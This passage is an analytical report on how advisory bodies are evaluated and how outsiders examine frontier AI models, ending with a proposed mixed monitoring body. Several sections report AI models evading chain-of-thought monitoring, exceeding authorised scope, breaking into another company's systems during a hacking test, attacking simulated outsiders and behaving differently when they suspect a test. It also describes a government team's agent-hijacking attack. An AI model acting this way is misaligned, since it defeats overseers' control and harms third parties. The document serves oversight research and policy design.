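The figures come from the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) and its *Safety Recommendations* web page. The website counts each recommendation once, while the annual report apparently counts it once for each organisation that receives it. The 90 per cent figure overstates the NTSB's success because it excludes open recommendations, and a recommendation can stay open for years after an agency has given an unacceptable answer. The 15 per cent figure compares one year's successes with a backlog from many years, so it is too low.

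Outsiders have produced less favourable counts. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the aviation regulator since 2000 ended in unacceptable action or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. An analysis by a journalism centre, described in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), found that the railway regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations.

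All these counts give small requests the same weight as large ones. One recommendation asked the pipeline regulator only to publish a bulletin promoting safety management systems, and it was counted as carried out in 2025 once the regulator had done so.

They also leave out the effect of the accident itself. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. He was under great pressure to do something, though the NTSB's finding about the airspace's design probably influenced what he did. The final report, in January 2026, contained 50 recommendations. Six months later, the NTSB's chair acknowledged steps by Congress but said the country was no closer to addressing many of the serious safety gaps.

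The board also keeps a list of "safety actions" that came out of its investigations, 356 of them in 2025. This list includes some effects that a tally of accepted recommendations misses. That May, a light rail vehicle failed to stop at a terminus in Norristown, Pennsylvania, and hit the bumping post. While working with the investigators, the operator cut the speed limit on the approach to its terminal stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour. A monitoring body could keep a similar list of changes that an operator makes after a question at a meeting.

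These two American examples apply only partly to a body with mixed membership. An FDA committee usually answers a yes-or-no question about one product, for an agency that can refuse to license it. The NTSB writes after an accident, when people are paying attention, and the transport secretary is legally required to reply within 90 days. A local nuclear commission asks several organisations many loosely related questions and tries to help prevent an accident. It may also face only one major decision in ten years, too few for a meaningful percentage. Its evaluators will have to rely much more on drafts, files and interviews.

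### Advice that took effect years later

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution advised British governments from 1970 to 2011 and produced 33 reports. Susan Owens studied its whole history in a 2015 book, which Fisher reviews in *The Enigma of Expertise*. Owens concluded that people in power did not always like the commission's advice but that it could still be influential in the end. She served on the commission from 1998 to 2008, according to the University of Oxford's *Expert advice and environmental policy*, so her study is partly an insider's account.

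The commission's fifth report, published in January 1976, is a good test case. Britain controlled pollution of air, water and land separately, so a factory could clean up its smoke by putting the waste in a river. The commission wanted a single inspectorate to find the "best practicable environmental option" for all three together.

In April 1976 a minister promised to consider the recommendations "as speedily as possible", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates (Hansard, 1976). The government was still considering them in July 1978 (Hansard, *Air pollution*). A different government replied in December 1982 that it wholly supported the concept but declined to create the inspectorate (Hansard, 1982). In a debate the following March, a member of the House of Lords complained of "seven years of silence" and pointed out that ministers called the commission's logic "unassailable"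 while doubting its practical use (Hansard, 1983).

The government set up a single pollution inspectorate in 1987, and the Environmental Protection Act of 1990 introduced integrated control of the most polluting industries. An evaluation in 1979 would have found no effect, and one in 1983 would have found that the government had politely refused. Science in Parliament (2013) notes that some of the commission's reports were ahead of their time and that governments adopted the measures only much later.

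A short evaluation period therefore favours advice that is easy to adopt. A body that expects its funder to judge it after three years has a reason to recommend bulletins rather than inspectorates.

Waiting longer to measure a body's influence gives other causes more time to accumulate. At a discussion of the book, the political scientist Albert Weale attributed the change in British environmental policy partly to the growing influence of continental European ideas, according to CSaP's *Knowledge Expertise and the Policy Process*. The strongest evidence of the commission's influence is that the 1990 act used its phrase, "best practicable environmental option". This shows where Parliament got the idea, but without the commission Britain might still have adopted something similar under another name.

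Owens thinks the most promising explanation of such cases is that advice gradually changes how people understand a problem, and that advisers and officials work out together where science ends and policy begins. If so, an evaluator should count the recommendations officials adopt and also check whether they have started to use the body's terms and ask its questions.

A body whose advice has had no effect can also make the excuse that its influence is merely delayed, and people remember reports that eventually had influence better than those that never did. The members should therefore say in advance what signs of progress they expect, and by when.

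### A one-page evaluation plan

The plan below needs a few days' work a year and an outside reviewer every five years. It relies mainly on predictions of what the decision-maker would do without the body's advice. Suppose outsiders estimate that each of ten recommendations has a 30 per cent chance of being adopted without that advice. Three adoptions would then be no evidence of influence, because that is the number expected without it. Six or more would happen without influence only about one time in twenty, provided the estimates were right and the decisions were independent of each other.

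1. Record the baseline. Before giving advice, save the decision-maker's current plan, with its date, and note who else is asking for changes.
2. Collect dated predictions. Ask at least three informed people outside the body to estimate the chance that the decision-maker will adopt each recommendation without the advice. Leave the estimates with a third party until after the decision, so that they can't affect it.
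3. Mark the contested items in advance. These are the recommendations to which the outsiders give less than an even chance. Keep a separate list of those the members dropped because they expected a refusal.
4. Look for anticipation. Once a year, have someone independent ask officials and the operator, in confidence, which plans they changed because they expected the body's questions. Ask for a document from the time that shows the change.
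5. Publish a yearly count. Report contested items separately, and show adopted, partly adopted, refused and unanswered recommendations, including those from earlier years.
6. Review the record after five years. Choose a reviewer whom neither the body nor the decision-maker employs. The reviewer should trace at least three contested decisions through files and interviews, including one that the body lost, and compare them with similar decisions elsewhere if there are any.
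7. Return to the refusals after ten years. Check whether the decision-maker has since adopted any of them, what else had changed by then, and whether the files or the wording lead back to the body.

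## Who outside the companies examines frontier AI models today

The company that builds a frontier AI model decides whether to release it. The leading developers have safety frameworks, internal rules that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Company staff run most of the tests and judge which capability threshold a model has reached. Outsiders mostly take part at the company's invitation.

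### How OpenAI held back one model and released the next

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised in internal tests. Reuters reported this in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. A company can therefore stop itself, even to its own disadvantage, but outsiders could not check how serious the failures were or what OpenAI would accept as a fix.

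By late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a system card, the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on his blog, thezvi. OpenAI determined that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and, for the first time in a model it had released, its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It also disclosed that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI was candid about these results, but it set the thresholds, judged the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough.

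OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee that can delay a release, so it takes part in the decision and is not a monitoring body. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept total control only over the narrow area of safety when the company restructured, under commitments that state attorneys general had secured. Those commitments give the attorneys general some influence over OpenAI, but they don't give outsiders a role in its tests.

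Companies also set the pace of their own work. In early December Anthropic postponed its next frontier training run until at least January 2027 and introduced a 14-day wait before anyone can use a newly trained frontier model for research, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An outside examiner could use those two weeks to study the model before the company relies on it.

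### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It has listed the occasions for a test: a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, a developer changes a system significantly after release, or outside research reveals new ways to draw out a model's capabilities. Adding a tool such as web search can count as a significant change. Testing on these occasions is closer to monitoring than a single check before launch. The institute publishes some of its findings, but it has no statutory right to see a model and no power to block its release.

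Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of what these agreements can achieve. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. CAISI's staff then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

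A company has good reason to welcome advice like this, because the flaws would have harmed its own customers. The example doesn't show how OpenAI would respond if an institute advised it to postpone a profitable launch.

### Independent evaluators and their terms

A few dozen specialised organisations run most other outside tests. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and the nonprofit SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

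Outside evaluators often have little time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but received only four. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

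METR's control over what it publishes has varied between companies. When METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it read the model's raw chain of thought, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The second arrangement is better because the evaluator makes the final decision on the text, though both let the company influence it before publication.

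An evaluator can also refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic released the model anyway, which Apollo had no power to prevent. An evaluator may refuse because it lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion, so a refusal is not necessarily a warning.

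### Who pays the evaluators

According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo charges the companies it assesses the market rate, never lets its fee depend on the result, and turns down grants and investments from companies whose models it expects to evaluate. It also excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. These are sensible rules for an auditor, but Apollo still depends on repeat business from the companies it assesses.

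METR takes no payment from AI companies. It is funded by donations, including about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, announced in 2024. But it uses the companies' models without paying for all the computing power, and it has disclosed that this and its access to unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies. The British institute has the advantage of public money, around £66 million a year by its own account, but it also depends on the companies for access.

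The social scientist Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps. He says they do not cover evaluators' recent employment at an AI company, past consulting or pending job offers, and that they allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also describes an evaluator who treats a company leniently in the hope of being hired there or invited to the next test.

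Better disclosure rules could close most of these gaps, but evaluators will still worry about being invited back as long as the companies issue the invitations. Excluding everyone with a past in the industry would leave fewer qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before evaluating AI for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

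### What the law adds

NPR reported in late September 2026 that no law required developers to have their models evaluated by a third party. The EU's AI Act recommends such evaluations to large developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that without a mandate the companies "have all the bargaining power".

American legislators have proposed several kinds of auditor. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol in a public register. In Congress, the Frontier Act would require larger developers to undergo an independent audit every year and publish quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The audit would check compliance, so the auditor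 could catch a company that breaks its own framework but might have no grounds to criticise one that follows a weak framework.

States can also sue. In November, California took OpenAI to court over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over documents it would never show a voluntary evaluator. But a lawsuit usually begins after the harm and covers only what the parties dispute.

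The European Union has gone furthest in giving outside experts a route to a binding decision. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which bring stricter duties. The panel has to give its reasons and the relevant facts.

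The Commission may respond by demanding documents or evaluating the model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can ultimately restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. But an alert does not oblige it to do any of this. The panel therefore resembles the audit offices that Bovens describes, which rely on others to act. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026, so the panel has had little time to use this route.

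The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI are better known, but they assess research on the field as a whole and don't examine individual models before release. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, compares the companies and sends them questionnaires. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named five outside organisations that had tested its o3 model and said testers had received early versions as well as the final candidates. Such surveys help identify which companies use outside testers, but they can't establish whether a particular model is safe to release.

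### Two pledges and an accord

An evaluator who tests a finished model from outside learns little about how the company trained it or what staff noticed during training. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to some of its systems, documents or people.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually received, according to Reuters, and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, the report left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that how they drafted and redacted the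 report reflected a worry that a harsher process might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" the same day. OpenAI later said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

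On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document contains four measures, one of which is independent evaluation. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it doesn't specify how evaluators should work or what they should see. A company can therefore comply with it while giving evaluators far less access than Altman promised.

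### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

In mid-September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend $1 billion or more over the next five years on AI safety in general, not just evaluation.

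Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, announced in December 2025, to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. A damaging report on Claude, Anthropic's model, could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as its relations with a client. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the conflict. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

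In Accenture's favour, it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small evaluator could. But the joint business group gives it a stronger reason to want Anthropic to do well than a nonprofit like METR has. An ordinary financial auditor would have trouble defending such an arrangement with a client.

The companies were also negotiating over what evaluators could publish. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control because they feared for their trade secrets. As late as 5 October they wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. One proposal would have company staff observe the evaluators at work, and another would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time.

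Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But with new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

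Anthropic's distinction is awkward because it would give the least freedom to publish to evaluators with no record in the field, the ones readers have most reason to doubt. OpenAI's answer also didn't describe all its earlier work. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood had each sent one researcher to review the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The two nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future.

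### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) or the safeguards that should catch it when it doesn't.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
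| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, on monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire also publishes what it learns |

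Apollo's terms are the best documented. OpenAI gives it selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it makes the company look bad. Under the same principle, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential passages from its report, including evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can tell readers how the gaps weaken the report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. It is a clear improvement on the summer, when METR and Redwood could not even disclose the redactions.

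The rules for talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can suggest names, but it can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. It also can't publish what an employee says unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Without those logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that the company had refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions. But an engineer who knew that OpenAI would hear about his remark might well decide not to make it.

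The evaluators also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to this in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees, who are useful because "They tell you what you're missing." Unlike documents prepared for an evaluator, old messages would show what staff worried about before they knew anyone would check. They would also contain a lot of private and commercial material, which gives OpenAI a reason to restrict access, but it could still allow a supervised search of relevant channels.

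OpenAI's earlier principles for assessors, reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), also ask for time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model lies to its users, which people may need to know at once. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates these two cases and follows the usual computer security practice of warning the developer first about exploitable flaws.

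### Critics, dismissals and a dispute over scope

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI controls too much of an examination of itself. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams, and that it sets different terms for each organisation. In October METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, ideally with the access that an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed study is narrower. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects as a first step but says that none of them performs an evaluator's main function of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

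OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides can be right, because access to training records and unreleased models is far more than outsiders usually get but far less than an employee has.

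The argument became more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information while collaborating with outsiders on safety. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He later called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly withdraw. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

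Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have had a real breach of confidentiality to deal with and also wanted to narrow the evaluators' access. The public evidence isn't enough to judge whether the dismissals were fair. Whatever the reason for them, employees who deal with outside evaluators now have reason to be more careful about what they share.

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). According to an Arabic news report, Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), a technical employee at OpenAI answered that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model.

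If the employee is right, Apollo may still have a lot of material. But its four questions also cover the tests that OpenAI runs and how models behave when staff use them, and Apollo can't answer those parts from records of a single training run. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. The pilot has months to run, so the scope could still change.

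### Compared with a mixed monitoring body

None of these arrangements meets the full definition of a monitoring body with mixed membership, though several have parts of it.

| Arrangement | Are opposed interests represented? | Does it continue over time? | Who grants access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | No, government specialists | Yes, while the agreements last | The company |
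| Evaluators testing before release | No, technical specialists | Usually one model at a time | The company |
| Faculty at Anthropic | No, a commercial partner | Intended, with details unsettled in the autumn | The company |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No, four separate technical teams | Pilots, with further work planned | The company |
| EU scientific panel | No, independent experts | Yes | The Commission, using legal powers |

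None of these arrangements has mixed membership. They give no seat to the banks and hospitals that a model could help criminals attack, to the company's own workers, or to people who think nobody should build such models. The evaluators sometimes disagree with OpenAI, but they come from the same small field and OpenAI chose them. At Fessenheim, by contrast, the operator had to answer questions from associations it would never have hired.

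OpenAI's four assessors also have no common task. Each has its own subject, access and report, so Apollo and Transluce could both miss a problem that appears only when someone compares training records with the company's tests. The Nord-Cotentin group reduced this risk by giving ACRO a seat in every working group.

The largest gap concerns the release decision. The evaluators mostly study models and safeguards, and the company decides in private how much weight to give their findings. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

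## Designing a mixed body to monitor frontier AI releases

A mixed body that monitored AI releases would have to work quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. It confirmed that the model had reached that level on 1 September and began the rollout on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

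Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. Hospitals, banks and power companies have an interest in whether the safeguards on such a model work.

The Nord-Cotentin group took two years to give its first answer about leukaemia, but it began without a record of discharges or an established procedure. A standing body could settle its procedure, questions and rights of access before any warning came.

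### What outsiders could check in 27 days

The period had 18 full working days before release, and the outside testers had only part of that time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version, and could read the model's chain of thought for two of them. Astra wrote in 41 and 51 per cent of samples at its two highest reasoning settings that it might be under test. Apollo therefore thought that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute did not complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks. These details come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

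The US government also reviewed the model under a voluntary agreement whose terms are not public. When Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, what the review involved, he called it the "standard testing process" and declined to elaborate.

Two of the published tests suggest different conclusions about Astra. In one, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target nearby that they had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the target in 56 per cent of tests and that Astra never did. In the other, the British institute simulated a hacking test in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

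Both results can be right, because the tests offered different temptations and instructions. The British institute also warned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might act differently in a real network. But a reader who saw only the first result would think better of the model than one who saw both. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how its test related to Astra's training. A mixed body could have asked about this before the release, since a model may pass a test that resembles its training and still misbehave elsewhere.

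### Four existing proposals

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) makes the oldest of the main proposals, an observatory modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The observatory would keep a database of incidents and a register of important AI systems, collect basic facts about the industry, study effects on areas such as jobs and health, offer model laws, and publish an annual report. Its members would include governments, scientific bodies and universities. It would leave governments to prescribe policy. The register and incident database would help anyone who had to judge a release, but the annual report would usually come too late to inform that judgement.

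In July, Mehta (2026) proposed an early-warning scheme in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrowing from the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The scheme covers models that companies use internally. In its first layer, company staff, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities or security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to a specialist working group. These groups would include government evaluators, academics, campaign groups and company engineers, and the engineers would step aside when their own employer's report came up.

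The second layer ties controls to three measurements. The first multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, to estimate how much damage it could do. The second counts hours of hostile testing, adjusted for the testers' independence and access. Under Mehta's provisional scoring, 100 hours by a fully independent tester count as 100 if the tester has the model's weights, and as 20 if the tester can only send it questions. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor results would trigger controls such as isolation from networks, slower deployment and more audits. Mehta concedes that companies would try to game the figures and that the American agencies he has in mind have no mandate to enforce them.

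*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) calls for a supervisor with the power to halt a large training run, a release or the use of agents outside a sealed environment. Companies would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its supervisor directly. Each company would also publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. The plan starts with publication, which a company can do alone, followed by contracts and then law. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the proposal.

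In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) lists what companies could disclose before a large training run, including its dates, the computing power, the expected capabilities, and which outsiders will test the model and for how long. He doesn't propose a monitoring body. Companies already hold this information, so disclosing it should take little extra work. Release dates and costs may be commercially sensitive, and security details could help an attacker. He would therefore make some of the information public and share the rest only with trusted recipients, such as the company's home government.

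| Proposal | Mixed membership? | Powers? |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Observatory | Partly: governments, scientific bodies and universities | None |
| Mehta's early-warning scheme | Yes, in the working groups and on an oversight board | Controls tighten when measurements cross a threshold; voluntary at first |
| *Who Can Say No?* | No, professional supervisors | None at first, then a right to halt work under contract or law |
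| Belfield's list | Creates no body | None |

Mehta's scheme comes closest to mixed membership, but it would do more than monitor. The design below leaves the release decision to the company. It takes the idea of early disclosures from Belfield and also uses the common fund. Nobody has tried this design, and its numbers are based on judgement.

### Mandate and seats

For each model, the body should ask whether the evidence supports the company's safety claims and which serious harms those claims leave out. The Nord-Cotentin group made progress because it turned a quarrel about nuclear power into a question that members could answer by calculation. Asking about omitted harms is meant to keep the body's work from becoming as narrow as that of the old French commission on genetic engineering. Members who think nobody should build frontier models could still take part, but the body would not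 issue opinions on whether such models should be built.

The body's mandate should continue after a model's release. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A body that had stopped monitoring Astra on 3 September would have missed them. The Fessenheim commission has followed its plant from start-up into dismantling, and an AI body should follow a model until the company withdraws it.

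Eighteen voting members would be enough to represent the main interests:

- four from organisations that a misused model could harm, such as hospitals, banks, power companies and the people who maintain open-source software;
- three from users who would lose by needless delay or restriction, including security teams that want the model to find flaws;
- three from campaign groups, at least one of which opposes further development;
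- two from unions, one of them speaking for AI workers;
- four independent scientists, one of whom studies how organisations fail;
- two from public testing institutes.

The body includes security teams because a company can also be too cautious. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The body includes a specialist in organisations because the Nord-Cotentin commission's inquiries stalled when they reached management. Each organisation should pick its own delegate, instead of the AI company choosing the members, as Google did for its AI council, which lasted nine days.

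The company under review would attend and answer questions without a vote, as EDF does at Fessenheim. Its competitors would leave the room, since they could profit from its secrets and from a delay.

### Money and access

The companies should pay into a common fund under a five-year contract that a court can enforce. The best precedent is the Alaskan oil council's contract with Alyeska. The new body could reasonably start with 17 staff, the same number as that council. Nobody at an AI company should control the staff's pay or careers. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software that astronauts' lives depend on.

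Five members would form a cleared subgroup to read confidential material, an arrangement Switzerland and Finland have used for nuclear files. The campaign groups would choose one of the five. In Astra's case, the most useful document would have been the internal Safeguards Report, which the system card only summarizes. The full report informed the OpenAI Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to release.

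The subgroup would question the people who had tested the model rather than test it again, much as the Huawei oversight board relied on the engineers who read the source code. This would save weeks, but the members could miss a problem that no tester had looked for. They would need the right to choose which staff they interview and to state publicly what they had not seen.

### The opinion and its later evaluation

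For each release, the members would write a two-page opinion setting out which claims the evidence supports, which tests remain unfinished and who disagrees with which sentence. A phrase like the Huawei board's "limited assurance" is useful if the reasons follow it. If the company quoted the opinion, it would have to publish it in full, to prevent omissions like the one in COGEMA's press release, which left out the reservation in the Nord-Cotentin findings.

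A named executive would answer each recommendation before the release. The US energy secretary has 45 days to answer recommendations from the American nuclear weapons safety board, but the executive would have to answer within two or three days.

The company would give its current release plan to a third party as soon as the review began. Evaluators could later measure the body's influence by comparing that plan with what the company did, as they can compare the FDA's decision on peptides with its staff's written advice.

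### An illustrative calendar for Astra

The members should agree their standing questions long before any release. Five would cover much of the ground:

1. What can the model do that its predecessor could not, and has anyone outside the company confirmed it?
2. Which version did each outside tester receive, for how long, and what did they leave unfinished?
3. Did anyone outside the company test the final safeguards?
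4. How often did the model suspect a test, and how does that affect the results?
5. What would make the company restrict or withdraw the model after release?

The third question comes from an earlier release, GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the British institute could not verify the model's final safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

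The middle column of the table gives the real events. The right-hand column illustrates what might have happened if the body had already existed and OpenAI had signed its contract.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the body could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August (day 0) | Warned that Astra might be Critical | Received the release plan and answers to the standing questions |
| 10–14 August | Worked on safeguards | Subgroup read the files; all members proposed extra questions |
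| 18 August (day 11) | Wrote publicly about the pace of internal development | Published a short note on Astra's use inside the company |
| 20–21 August | Worked on safeguards | Subgroup questioned OpenAI's staff and the outside testers together |
| 28 August (day 21) | Restarted a large training run | Sent OpenAI the opinion, with dissents |
| 1 September (day 25) | Confirmed the Critical level and called the safeguards sufficient | Received OpenAI's answer to each recommendation |
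| 3 September (day 27) | Began the rollout | Published the opinion and the answers |
| Early December | | Published a first review of the model in use |

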